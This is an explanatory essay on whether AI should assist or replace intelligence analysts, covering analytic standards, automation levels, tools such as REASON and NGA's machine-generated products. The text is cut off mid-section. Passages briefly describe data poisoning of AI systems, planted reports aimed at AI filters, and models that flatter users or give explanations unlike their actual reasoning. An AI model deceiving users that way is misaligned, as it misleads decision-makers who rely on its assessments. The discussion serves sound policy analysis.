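# Assisting or replacing intelligence analysts with AI: error rates, speed, accountability and the quality of judgement

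## What intelligence analysts do, and what it means to assist or replace them

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other possible threats into assessments that officials can use. The information comes from intercepted communications, satellite images, human sources and public material such as news reports. Analysts at agencies like the CIA compare it and write down what they think is happening or will happen. An analytic judgement is a conclusion of this kind, stated with its likelihood and the analysts' confidence in it. The assessments sent to decision-makers are called finished intelligence, and the intercepts and cables they are based on are called raw reporting.

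AI systems can now do much of this work, from translating and sorting reports to drafting the finished product, so agencies have to decide how much of it to hand over. An agency could use AI to help an analyst who still forms the judgement, have AI produce the judgement without an analyst, or send some cases to AI and others to people. To compare these arrangements, one has to know where in the work people make judgements, which they do at more stages than the word "analysis" suggests.

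### From a question to a report

Agencies usually describe their work as a cycle. The five steps in the CIA's *The intelligence cycle* are planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination.

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) built an exercise around a real attack. On 4 April 2017, sarin, a nerve gas, killed at least 86 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria in an area where the government's opponents were strong. Everyone accepted that the gas had escaped, but they disagreed about how. The American, British, French and German governments said the Syrian air force had dropped it. Syria, Russia and Iran said Syrian aircraft had dropped ordinary bombs, which hit a store or factory where insurgents kept the gas. In the exercise, which is set a few days after the attack,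 a military leader wants a written briefing before deciding how to proceed.

Planning turns the leader's need into questions, such as "Who released the gas?" and "Will it happen again?", which call for different evidence. Whoever chooses the questions is already judging what matters. Collection then gathers material from human sources, images, intercepted signals and open sources, and somebody also has to choose where to look.

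Processing includes tasks that sound clerical, such as translating foreign texts, decoding messages and putting reports from human sources into a standard format. There is often more material than anyone can process in time, so staff also have to do triage, sorting what comes in by how much attention it deserves. For their exercise, Nitzl and colleagues collected 50 news articles, some from outlets that publish in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian. About a third were directly relevant to the attack, another third mentioned it in passing, for instance in stock market news, and the rest had nothing to do with it. Every article contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so a keyword search on those terms would return all 50.

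In the analysis step, the analyst weighs the sources against each other. A Russian official, a witness from the town and an American spokesman may each have a reason to favour one version of events. The analyst also forms hypotheses, including at least the two that the governments put forward, and asks what evidence would distinguish them, such as whether the bomb fragments fit a chemical weapon or whether anybody had reported a gas store in the town beforehand. The analyst then reaches a conclusion and decides how strongly to state it. In the dissemination step, the leader receives the result on paper or in a briefing, and the leader's reaction usually starts another round of questions.

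In practice, the steps in the diagram overlap, and an impatient official may ask for raw material before any analyst has assessed it. The US agencies' public account, *How the IC Works*, adds continuous evaluation of products for relevance, bias, accuracy and timeliness, with feedback from the officials who receive them. Even so, the cycle shows that choices made at earlier steps have fixed much of the evidence by the time an analyst compares hypotheses. AI tools are often used at those earlier steps.

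### The rules for stating a judgement

In October 2002 the US agencies issued a joint estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction that was badly wrong, and the rules American analysts now write under grew partly out of that failure. The National Intelligence University, a US government college for intelligence officers, counts the estimate among those that used the language of confidence without explaining it. The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring evaluators to check, among other things, whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007.

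The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, revised the directive in January 2015 and, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*, again in June 2023. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which cover how analysts handle sources, reasoning, uncertainty and alternatives.

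Several of the nine standards deal with evidence. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate the underlying information from their assumptions and conclusions, and state any assumption the argument depends on. They must also assess other plausible explanations, especially where an unlikely event would have large effects. Other standards concern the reader, who should get something relevant, a clear argument, an explanation of how the judgement differs from earlier ones, and visuals where these help. Another standard is accuracy, under which analysts should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Some requirements apply to the product and others to the analyst, which starts to matter once a machine writes the text.

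The remaining standard covers uncertainty, and it rests on a distinction between likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is about the event. Writers must pick their words from one of two matching sets, each tied to a range of probability:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
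| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence in a judgement depends on how much material there is, how good it is, how sound the logic is and how well the analyst understands the topic. Nitzl and colleagues give a three-step scale. High confidence means that good information from several kinds of collection allows a clear judgement. Moderate confidence means that the evidence allows more than one reading, or is plausible but uncorroborated. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary.

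In an invented piece of finished intelligence on the Syrian case, an analyst writes: "Syrian government forces are unlikely to use sarin again in the next three months." The word "unlikely" commits the analyst to a probability between 20 and 45 per cent. The analyst gives the confidence level in a separate sentence, because ODNI forbids writers to combine it with a likelihood in one: "We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one source and on our assumption that the US missile strike will deter the government."

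The probability an analyst gives and the analyst's confidence in it can vary independently. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a general's plans might also write "roughly even chance", but with low confidence. A leader who reads that judgement should expect the next good report to change it a lot, whereas the estimate for the coin will not change that way.

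The bands also affect how one counts errors. If an analyst writes "likely" a hundred times and chooses the word well, between 20 and 45 of those events should fail to happen. One miss therefore shows very little about the analyst's judgement, and comparing a person with a machine requires many judgements with outcomes that somebody can check later.

### Why intelligence is an unusual setting for AI

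Checking outcomes is harder in intelligence than in most fields where people have tested AI. A hospital testing a system that reads scans can compare the system's answers with biopsy results, but intelligence agencies often have nothing comparable.

Intelligence analysts work with secret and incomplete evidence. Because of the secrecy, an agency can't always use the best tool on the open market. Nitzl and colleagues observe that military analysts usually have only keyword search, because text databases have to sit in a secure environment. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that the tradecraft standards were designed for scarce, secret information and long written reports, and that those conditions no longer hold. It cites the US agency that handles satellite imagery and maps, which by 2023 was taking in 70,000 new data points every second. That volume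 is a good reason to use machines for sorting, but it doesn't mean the scarcity has ended, since an agency can have huge amounts of data and still lack the one document that would show what a foreign leader intends.

Unlike doctors looking for tumours, intelligence analysts also face adversaries who can adapt to the software they use. ODNI lists "denial and deception", meaning the hiding of true information and the planting of false information, among the factors that affect a source's quality. A foreign service that learns how an agency's system ranks reports can write reports that it will rank highly, and can use AI to produce them in bulk.

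The events that matter most are also rare. If an attack comes on one day in a thousand, a system that predicts "no attack" every day will be right 99.9 per cent of the time but miss every attack. There are few past wars or coups to learn the warning signs from, and they differ from one another.

Finally, it may never become clear whether a judgement was right. Governments gave incompatible accounts of Khan Shaykhun, and a leader's private intentions may remain unknown. If officials act on a warning and the attack then doesn't come, nobody can be sure whether the warning was right. ODNI ties the checking of accuracy to the time "when all necessary information is available", but for some judgements that information never becomes available.

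Human analysts face all four difficulties too, as the Iraq estimate showed, so the difficulties alone are no reason to prefer people to machines. But they make it hard to find out which is better, so much of the evidence has to come from medicine, forecasting and other fields where the correct answer eventually becomes known.

### Augmentation, replacement and delegation

Augmentation means that AI helps with steps of the work while an analyst makes the judgement and is responsible for it. In the Syrian case, software might translate the Arabic reports, find the relevant passages and generate arguments against the analyst's favoured hypothesis, but the analyst would decide what to conclude.

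Under replacement, AI produces the judgement or the whole product without an analyst forming it. Somebody may still approve the result, as a manager might approve a machine-generated report like the one the CIA has produced. This approval is review, in which a person checks a machine's output before anyone uses it. The reviewer need not have worked out the judgement themselves.

Delegation means assigning each case or subtask to either the machine or an analyst under a set rule. An agency could let a system count the aircraft at a Syrian airfield every morning and report the number directly, but always give an analyst the question of who ordered the gas attack. It could also send analysts only the images the system is uncertain about and let the system report on the rest.

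Augmentation and replacement are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a report on research that could improve intelligence analysis, describes how analysts might one day work with AI agents. In that scenario, when a formal report is due, the analyst selects a working hypothesis, the system drafts the report and the analyst reviews the draft. This is augmentation because the analyst chose the hypothesis. If the system chose it and the analyst only reviewed the draft, it would be replacement, even though the draft could be identical.

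Many writers on the subject decide whether AI should assist or replace analysts before comparing the two. In their introduction, Nitzl and colleagues start from the premise that AI should assist analysts, not replace them, and that analysts must always be able to understand the information behind an assessment. Their experiment compared people with and without an AI tool, but did not test the tool alone.

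### Stages and levels of automation

An analyst's job can be divided into functions, rather than treated as one thing that AI will or will not replace. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine might perform: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting on the decision. Designers can automate each to a different degree.

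Parasuraman and colleagues drew their degrees of automation from an older ten-step scale. At the first step, the person does everything without the computer's help. At the second the computer offers a full list of options, at the third a short list, and at the fourth a single suggestion. At the fifth it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At the seventh it acts first and then tells the person, at the eighth it tells the person only if asked, and at the ninth only if it decides that it should. At the tenth it acts without regard to the person. The researchers wanted designers to choose a level for each function by considering its effect on the people involved, because automation changes human work as well as taking some of it away.

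The scheme fits intelligence if the "decision" is taken to mean an agency's choice of which judgement to put forward. The official who reads the report decides what to do about it. Acquiring information covers collection and triage, and acting covers dissemination.

deepCOM, the tool that Nitzl and colleagues tested, shows how one system can work at different levels of automation. It automatically labels every name, place, date and organisation in a text, replacing work that people in military intelligence still sometimes do by hand. It also shortens each article to between a third and a half of its length. Its search function helps the analyst by answering typed questions and showing the sources, but the analyst still has to weigh the evidence. deepCOM doesn't choose the final judgement or send anything to the military leader.

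Replacing an analyst with software at an early stage can still affect the judgement an analyst makes later. Nitzl and colleagues found that the labelling software sometimes put rare names in the wrong category, and that under some settings the summaries included too much material that came from the language model's training data and wasn't in the article. An analyst who reads only the summary would weigh that material as if the source had reported it. If triage software drops the one article that contradicts the rest, the analyst still makes the judgement but can't know that the article is missing.

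The National Academies also distinguished automated machines, which complete a set task in a predictable way, from autonomous ones, which can work out a course of action for a situation their designers didn't foresee. The committee preferred the word "semiautonomous" for intelligence work, to stress that people would stay involved in critical decisions. In 2019 it thought that suitable systems might not exist yet. They do now, so keeping people involved, which was partly a technical necessity in 2019, has become a design choice.

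### The same argument in 1960

In March 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in which each would do what the other did badly. He had recorded how he spent his working hours in 1957, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which included looking for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours making six sets of measurements comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

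In Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. People would also handle very improbable situations, whose combined probability, he pointed out, is often too large to ignore. The 85 per cent figure comes from his record of his own time, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate, but it makes the case for augmentation about as well as anything since. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and argued only that a long and fruitful period of partnership would come first, which might last 10, 15 or even 500 years.

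The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, took up the question the same year. In *The Computer*, Becker called computers "extensions of human skills" rather than Aladdin's lamps. He reported that the National Security Agency was trying out "profiles" of words and phrases for each analyst, which a machine compared with incoming reports to flag matches. Other programs produced abstracts by printing the four or five sentences that scored highest for significant words. In SAGE, the American air defence system, the computer calculated intercept times and assigned weapons, which people could hardly have done by hand in the time available, while people made the more important decisions about the threat. SAGE thus replaced people at one stage and assisted them at another, four decades before Parasuraman and colleagues published their model.

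Becker also noticed that staff feared the machine "taking over". He thought they might be reassured that in business, computers had neither cut the number of employees nor replaced individuals. His evidence came from the first few years of office computing, so it is weak evidence about machines that write.

In *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026), a member of the CIA's Senior Analytic Service, had an AI model rewrite Becker's article with "AI" in place of "computer" and as few other changes as possible. The passages on training, staffing and fear of the machine came through almost unchanged. Becker's statement that the machine does not "think" was a plain description in 1960, but in the rewritten version it reads as one side of a current dispute. His remark that smooth machine translation might be many years away now reads as a forecast that was too slow.

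Malphurs also used the model to help draft the essay, and found it quick and capable at comparing texts and writing a first version. Its drafts tended to sound authoritative on points that were uncertain, which is awkward for intelligence analysis, a field that uses seven grades of likelihood. This is one writer's experience with one essay, not with an intelligence assessment. Malphurs judged the technology strongest in preparatory work and weakest at deciding what matters, but added "at least for now", a qualification Licklider would have recognised.

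## The case for keeping the analyst as author

Most people who want analysts to keep making the judgements also want agencies to use much more AI. *Pioneering a New National Security* (2021), by the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes systems that collate information and highlight what analysts should look at, "supporting the decision-making process rather than determining it". *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study for the London think tank RUSI, found no use of AI in the field that could replace human judgement. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute, added that avoiding AI has its own risk. Under British standards, analysts should cover the available material comprehensively, and an agency without AI may miss patterns that no person could find.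 GCHQ commissioned the RUSI study and co-commissioned the Turing Institute's, so the three publications are not independent of one another.

The fullest statement of the case is *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, produced with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute after workshops in Washington and Canberra. The participants, who included former intelligence officers and people from companies that sell AI, agreed that generative AI would not replace analysts "for now". SCSP expected later models to take on more of the work, and told managers to plan for the systems of three to five years ahead. Any argument from 2024 or earlier therefore needs checking to see whether it depended on the models of the time.

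Between them, these writers give four reasons for leaving the judgement with an analyst: context, deception, novelty and the need for someone to question.

### Context that the machine lacks

SCSP imagines an analyst who uses AI to help forecast Russia's next moves in Ukraine. She checks the system's predictions against common sense, a "moral compass" and her tacit knowledge, which is what she knows from experience but couldn't easily write down. GCHQ wrote that AI doesn't take into account the wider context or things people take for granted, such as psychology and emotion. Babuta and colleagues quote Andrew Parker, then head of MI5, as saying that technology and data "will never tell us what is going on in people's heads".

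In the Syrian case, a colleague back from the region might have told an analyst over lunch that a certain general had fallen out with the president, a remark that would not be recorded in any database.

This argument has already lost some force. In 2021 GCHQ could describe AI as fit only for tightly defined problems, and then only with human support. That is not true of the models of 2026, which have also learned a good deal about psychology from text. An agency can give a model anything it writes down, and SCSP expected analysts to supply whole case files in this way. The argument still holds for knowledge that nobody recorded or that security rules keep off the system. An agency can reduce what the model lacks by recording more, though probably not to nothing.

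It is also unclear how much context improves a judgement. Babuta and colleagues acknowledge that studies since the 1950s have typically found statistical forecasts more accurate than professionals' unstructured judgement, across many fields. They reply that accuracy averaged over a group can mislead about one person, and that assessments of who will become violent work better with some professional judgement than with statistics alone. Their argument concerns violent offenders rather than foreign governments, and although it is a decent reason to combine statistics with judgement, it doesn't show that the professional should have the last word.

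### Material that an adversary has planted

Three former officers who recruited and ran human sources argued in The Cipher Brief in 2026 for treating an AI system like an informant, who might be brilliant and still be wrong, eager to please or working for the other side. Two of them had run sources whose reports checked out for months, but who had learned what headquarters wanted to hear and filled gaps in their knowledge with plausible guesses. The officers see the same danger in AI, because developers train models on people's ratings and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

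An adversary can exploit this kind of weakness. Babuta and colleagues describe "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a system's training data. The system might then classify a particular piece of malware as harmless. It is even simpler to plant false reports for a system already in use to pick up.

But people fall for planted material too. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), a notice from the US intelligence agencies' research arm, describes a source codenamed "Curveball". He supplied nearly all the American information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities, and he made it up. Analysts discounted or ignored the evidence against him.

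The argument therefore has to rest on the weaknesses that copies of a model share, not on a general claim that machines are gullible. Analysts differ in experience and temperament, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next, whereas every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A foreign service that obtains a copy can practise deceiving it. Checking with a second model may help less than hoped, since the former officers cite research in which different models' answers converged.

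Better models will catch more forgeries, but forgers will have better models too, so the argument from forgery should hold for longer than the argument from context. It doesn't quite show that an analyst should be the author, though, because an analyst who reads only what a filter selects can receive a planted report and never see the one that exposes it. The protection comes from the analyst's own access to raw reporting, and an agency could let that access shrink while keeping an analyst's name on every product.

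### Events with no precedent

GCHQ warned that AI works poorly where the past is a poor guide to the future. Babuta and colleagues give the example of terrorists, who vary so widely in background, behaviour and motive that no consistent profile exists. They also cite a project published in 2020 in which many researchers used machine learning and a rich dataset to predict how people's lives would turn out. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark.

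Of the four reasons, this one is the most likely to weaken as AI improves. The evidence concerns statistical models that look for patterns in past cases. A language model can reason about an unprecedented situation from geography, military doctrine and loose historical parallels, roughly as an analyst does. In 2024 SCSP thought most models struggled with causal analysis and with mapping one scenario onto another, but models have become much better at reasoning since.

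The life-outcomes project, too, gives reason to doubt both analysts and models. If so much data hardly helps, the outcomes may be hard for anyone to predict, and whoever writes the judgement should be less confident. An analyst might still be quicker to notice that a situation has no precedent. An agency could test this by giving analysts and models a mix of ordinary and strange cases and comparing how much their confidence drops on the strange ones.

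### Someone to question

A minister about to approve an air strike will want to ask analysts how they reached their conclusions. Hughes and colleagues studied what such decision-makers need through interviews and focus groups across the British government and a simulated exercise with senior officials. The officials trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They were more willing to trust AI findings that agreed with other sources they could interpret. The study recorded what officials were willing to trust, which may differ from what is reliable.

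SCSP argues that analysis loses credibility if policymakers can't understand how and why it used its evidence. Part of this argument will weaken, because a model can answer follow-up questions at any hour. Technologists at the SCSP workshops liked the idea of officials querying finished intelligence themselves, but the practitioners, mostly people who had worked as analysts or alongside them, worried that models would invent answers. A harder problem is that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its conclusion, though research could improve that too. Hughes and colleagues want experts to brief officials before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI, but think the briefings may become unnecessary as officials get used to the technology.

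Unlike a model, an analyst has something to lose by being wrong. An analyst who was wrong in March has to face the same minister in April, and both of them know it when the minister asks, "How sure are you?" The former officers in The Cipher Brief write, "Someone has to own the conclusion. AI cannot." This argument is about institutions, so it holds however good the software gets. But a manager who signs a machine's report would also be someone to blame, and it is disputed whether that is enough.

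### Six analysts and a video

Researchers were building tools for this kind of partnership before language models could write adequate reports. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes CISpaces, a tool designed with professional analysts. The analyst draws a diagram of claims and the evidence for and against each. The software then works out which sets of claims can be accepted together, and so which hypotheses remain plausible. It also tracks where each piece of information came from and who has handled it. One analyst explained that this matters because the same information can appear in several reports with different wording and look like several independent pieces.

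Toniolo and colleagues evaluated the tool by showing a ten-minute video of it to six expert analysts from Britain and the United States, who then answered 35 multiple-choice questions and 17 open ones. On most points they agreed that the tool would be useful and would improve their work. Their main complaint was the time it would take. One thought building the diagrams would increase the time required "tenfold", and another suggested the tool might be better for training.

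The study surveyed opinions. None of the six participants used CISpaces on a case as part of the evaluation, nobody scored the accuracy of an analytic judgement, and the researchers didn't test the software working alone. With so few people, the statistical model of their opinions gave odd results, such as a negative link between expecting better output and finding the tool useful. The study shows that experienced analysts are willing to let software check their reasoning, provided it doesn't slow them down.

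When the researchers asked about software that would turn the finished diagram into a written report, all six participants said it would be very useful. They were happy to let software write the prose as long as the reasoning was theirs.

### How REASON is meant to work

IARPA's REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is meant to provide such checks without the diagrams. Its manager, Steven Rieber, had earlier introduced analysts to structured methods of reasoning, but they told him the methods took too long. He described REASON, the replacement, in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*. The programme's official page, *REASON*, compares it to an automated grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning.

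The analyst first does the research and writes a draft. Suppose the draft calls another Syrian sarin attack unlikely, based on one source and an assumption about deterrence. The analyst then presses a button, and the software returns two kinds of comment.

One kind concerns evidence, which in this programme means information that supports or opposes a judgement, according to the homeland security news site HSToday. The software searches for relevant reports that the analyst hasn't used. It might find a report that a Syrian air base has just received new protective suits. The other kind concerns reasoning, the stated justification for the judgement. Reasoning is weak if it contains a logical flaw or fails to support the conclusion, so the software might flag that nothing in the draft supports the assumption about deterrence. The software is also meant to help the analyst work out which explanation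 has the strongest support.

The analyst then decides what to do with each comment. The analyst might discard a comment about suits if they are routine supplies, or change "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" if they look like preparation. In Rieber's example, the analyst finds contrary evidence and lowers the confidence level. Under the American standards, evidence against a claim should usually change its likelihood as well, and a tool that confused likelihood with confidence would teach bad habits. The revised draft then goes to colleagues and editors as before.

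Rieber told DefenseScoop that the programme stops at comments because software that wrote whole reports "would have to be just about perfect". The agencies, he said, can't risk a mistake in analysis that informs national security decisions. But that standard would also rule out human analysts, who are far from perfect, as Curveball showed, and whose work the agencies send out anyway. It is fairer to compare the software's errors with those of the people it would replace. Rieber also thought in 2023 that good automated reports were a long way off, and that forecast has aged badly.

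IARPA planned for an independent team to test whether the REASON software helps analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. Public results are hard to find, and the programme page describes the tests but gives no scores. Proposals were due in May 2023 and the plan allowed for 42 months of work, so testing could have run to the end of 2026 or beyond. REASON is a well-specified idea about how to divide the work, but it is not yet known whether it improves reports.

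### Before or after the analyst has a view

In REASON the analyst commits to a judgement before the software responds. With many other tools, the software contributes first. SCSP suggests asking a model for the ten most likely causes of unrest in a country before the analyst has settled on any, and it anticipates systems that write first drafts. It also recommends software that checks a finished argument for fallacies. It doesn't compare how using software before or after reaching a judgement affects the analyst, although the effects are likely to differ.

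The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one meets. Suppose that an analyst working alone would put the chance of another sarin attack at 30 per cent, and a model's estimate is 70. If the analyst writes first, the agency has two separate estimates, and the 40-point gap is a reason to check what information one reflects and the other doesn't. If the analyst sees the model's figure first and moves halfway towards it, the analyst writes 50. The gap shrinks to 20 points, which hides half of the disagreement from a manager comparing the two figures.

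If the model has the better record, analysts should move their estimates towards the model's. But their separate estimates are then lost, and without a file of them, an agency can't learn whether its analysts or its models are more often right, or on which subjects.

Putting the analyst first also has drawbacks. It gives up much of the time that AI could save, since the analyst does the research before getting any comments. It also anchors the analyst to the draft, because people defend what they have written. SCSP notes that analysts can become attached to an established line and read new evidence in its favour. Software that finds contrary evidence will not help an analyst who dismisses it, which makes the Curveball case a difficult one for REASON. Analysts could already see some of the evidence against Curveball, and they explained it away.

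The former officers' checklist in The Cipher Brief includes the right question, "What do we actually believe, independent of the AI?" But it comes fifth, after the user has read the AI's answer and checked its sources, when it is hard to form an independent view. An agency could easily move the question to the start. The analyst would spend two minutes writing down a probability and a reason, then use whatever AI is available, and file both the first and final probabilities. This would not remove anchoring, but it would let the agency measure how much the AI changes analysts' estimates and whether the final estimates are more accurate.

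### When help with the question shapes the answer

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that the analyst is the author, because software that selects the reports, proposes the topics and lists the hypotheses has made many of the decisions before the analyst starts. SCSP would like AI to help with all three. If a system suggests a paper on whether the Syrian government will use sarin again, an analyst who accepts the topic has partly accepted that the government used it before. The analyst can then reason carefully and independently but still be starting from a conclusion that someone else reached.

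Defenders usually reply that augmented intelligence aims to help experts ask the right questions, not to provide answers. Babuta and colleagues quote this reply from an article by a team at Palantir, a company that sells analysis software. It is a poor reply to this objection, because the critic is worried that the tool will affect which questions people ask.

Somebody always frames the question, with or without software, so the analyst needs to be able to see the frame and change it. Analysts who sort their own material pick out what suits their existing view, and SCSP thinks a model might do this less. The former officers would save the exact wording of every request, because the user's framing shapes the machine's answer too. Practitioners at the SCSP workshops didn't want filters to remove all but the most relevant reports, since analysts build their expertise and notice unexpected connections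 by reading material at the edges of their subject. Babuta and colleagues similarly warn against screening out details of a case because they weren't statistically significant in past data.

SCSP also suggests that people spot-check a random selection of what goes into the system. They could do the same with what it rejects. Suppose that 2 per cent of the reports a filter rejects are ones the analyst needed. An analyst who reads 20 rejected reports at random has about a one in three chance of finding at least one of them. Reading 100 raises the chance to 87 per cent, but takes much of the time the filter was supposed to save.

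## The case for letting machines produce intelligence on their own

The argument for letting machines produce intelligence unaided starts from a shortage of staff. Analysts who must read what a filter rejects lose much of the time the filter saved, and an agency that receives enough material will never have enough analysts to read it. Few officials openly call for replacing analysts, so this section draws the case from their statements about volume and competition, older research on prediction, and what their agencies have begun to do.

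### More material than anyone can read

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and makes maps for the US government, says it receives more data than human analysts can process. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025) that the agency stored more than 290 petabytes in Amazon's cloud and that its models produced millions of detections a day. A detection is a mark that software puts on an image where it finds, for example, a ship or a vehicle. If each check took ten seconds, checking a million detections would take about 350 analysts a full working day.

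Analysts will never look at much of this material, so the alternative to a machine's report on it is no report. A system that finds only 70 per cent of the ships in images nobody would have opened is still useful, provided its false alarms don't waste more effort than the real finds are worth. This is a strong argument for letting machines count ships, but a much weaker one for letting them judge who ordered the gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, because an analyst could read all the important evidence on that question.

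### Customers who can go elsewhere

Commanders and officials can already get AI-generated analysis on demand, as The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* points out. NGA has helped build this market. Its deputy director told Congress that more than 400,000 users had web access to commercial imagery and analytics through the agency, which delivered over 325 million unclassified images in 2025 (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). NGA also pays companies to detect vessels and monitor places for changes.

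A commander with commercial images and software may not wait a day for an analyst. The commander will then act on a machine's answer anyway, but one produced without secret sources or the agencies' tradecraft standards. On this view, an agency that insists on human authors loses readers without protecting anyone.

The same competition can support the opposite conclusion. The Cipher Brief piece argues that agencies should offer the rigorous methods that companies selling speed and scale may neglect. Which argument is better depends on the customer's question. Someone who wants to know whether a ship has left port will take the fastest reliable answer, but a minister considering an air strike may be willing to wait for a more rigorous one.

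### When the person makes the result worse

Human analysts also fail by their agencies' own standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them from hundreds written over a decade, and an internal review agreed that they broke tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics. This is weak evidence of how often analysts are wrong, since a biased report can reach a correct conclusion. The president appoints both the board and the CIA's director, so a critic could question how independent the finding was. A machine would not necessarily be less political, because whoever writes its instructions could bias all its reports at once.

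The more serious argument against human judgement comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that clinicians made by weighing information about a person with those made by putting it into a formula or table derived from past cases. The predicted outcomes included success in training, recovery from mental illness and parole violations. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in all but one the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

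Clinicians who are given a formula's answer and allowed to overrule it do so too often. Meehl saw why letting them overrule it was attractive. A formula might predict that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Reviewing later research in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from the formula made more wrong corrections than right ones.

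Suppose that a model answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, an analyst answers 80 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 questions, and the model will be right on 18 of those. If the analyst always overrules the model, the score falls from 90 to 80. If the analyst overrules it on a random half of the disagreements, the score falls to 85. If the analyst overrules it only on the eight disagreements where it is wrong, the score rises to 98. The analyst therefore improves the score only if more than half of the overrulings are correct, which is difficult for someone who is right in fewer than a third of the disagreements.

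This is the best argument for replacement, and meta-analyses have since tested it for people working with AI in many fields. But it requires an agency to know that the model is more accurate. Meehl's formulas came from many similar cases with known outcomes. An agency can collect such cases for aircraft at an airfield, but hardly for chemical attacks. The formulas also had the advantage of always giving the same answer for the same information, while a language model may answer differently when someone rewords the question.

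### Products that no human hand has touched

NGA has said more than any other US agency about producing intelligence without people. In June 2025 Whitworth told a conference that the agency now puts a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on products made by AI. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* quotes him describing such a product as "100 percent machine-generated". Whitworth believed that no other agency routinely used such a label. He wanted readers, including the president, to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions.

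The label covers several arrangements. It shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product, and software fills it in automatically. Software replaces the analyst when it reports on an image that nobody examined, but not when it only speeds up delivery of a report an analyst wrote. Whitworth didn't say how many products of each kind NGA sends, and the agency declined to release the label.

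He also said that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. These are large exceptions, because in his speech two weeks earlier he had named warning, targeting and safety as the core of NGA's work. The agency therefore seems readiest to do without people where a mistake does the least harm. That is sensible, but it makes NGA a less useful example for arguing that machines should write the judgements that matter most.

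NGA describes its automated maps in more detail than its other automated products. The agency made 7,500 new maps of Latin America within eight weeks of receiving the request. According to Whitworth, each map used to take about two months, and the new tools can produce one in 20 minutes. He estimated that the whole set would have taken seven and a half years by the old process, roughly 50 times as long. Errors in a map can mislead a pilot or a patrol, but making one doesn't require judging a foreign leader's intentions.

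Elsewhere the automation goes less far. Markham told Congress that tools for detecting changes, features and patterns do "about 30 percent of basic analytic work", though he didn't explain what counts as basic or how NGA measured the share. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports the usual sequence as Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who oversees operations at the agency, described it in June 2026. In his account, computer vision examines images first and helps the analyst choose which ones to look at. The analyst then works out what they mean, and those observations go back into the AI systems as data. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reports that NGA's current director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, has called the plan behind this a blueprint for an "AI first organization".

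Someone has to test the system if nobody reviews each product it makes. NGA began a pilot scheme in 2024 to accredit models against common standards, and had accredited two by May 2025. Such a scheme could show how often a model misses a ship under test conditions. Most agencies lack comparable figures for their analysts. The public evidence on the models is more limited. In *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs* (Whitworth, 2025), NGA's director told Congress that troops had confidence in AI-generated GEOINT, and supported this with figures for speed but none for error.

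### The CIA's first AI-generated report

The CIA's announcement concerned written intelligence, which is closer to what analysts regard as their own work. In May 2024, Fortune reported that officials still insisted generative AI would never replace human analysts. The agency was then using older AI to translate, and to alert analysts at home when something important happened. The alerts left out what had happened because it was classified, so analysts had to come in to find out.

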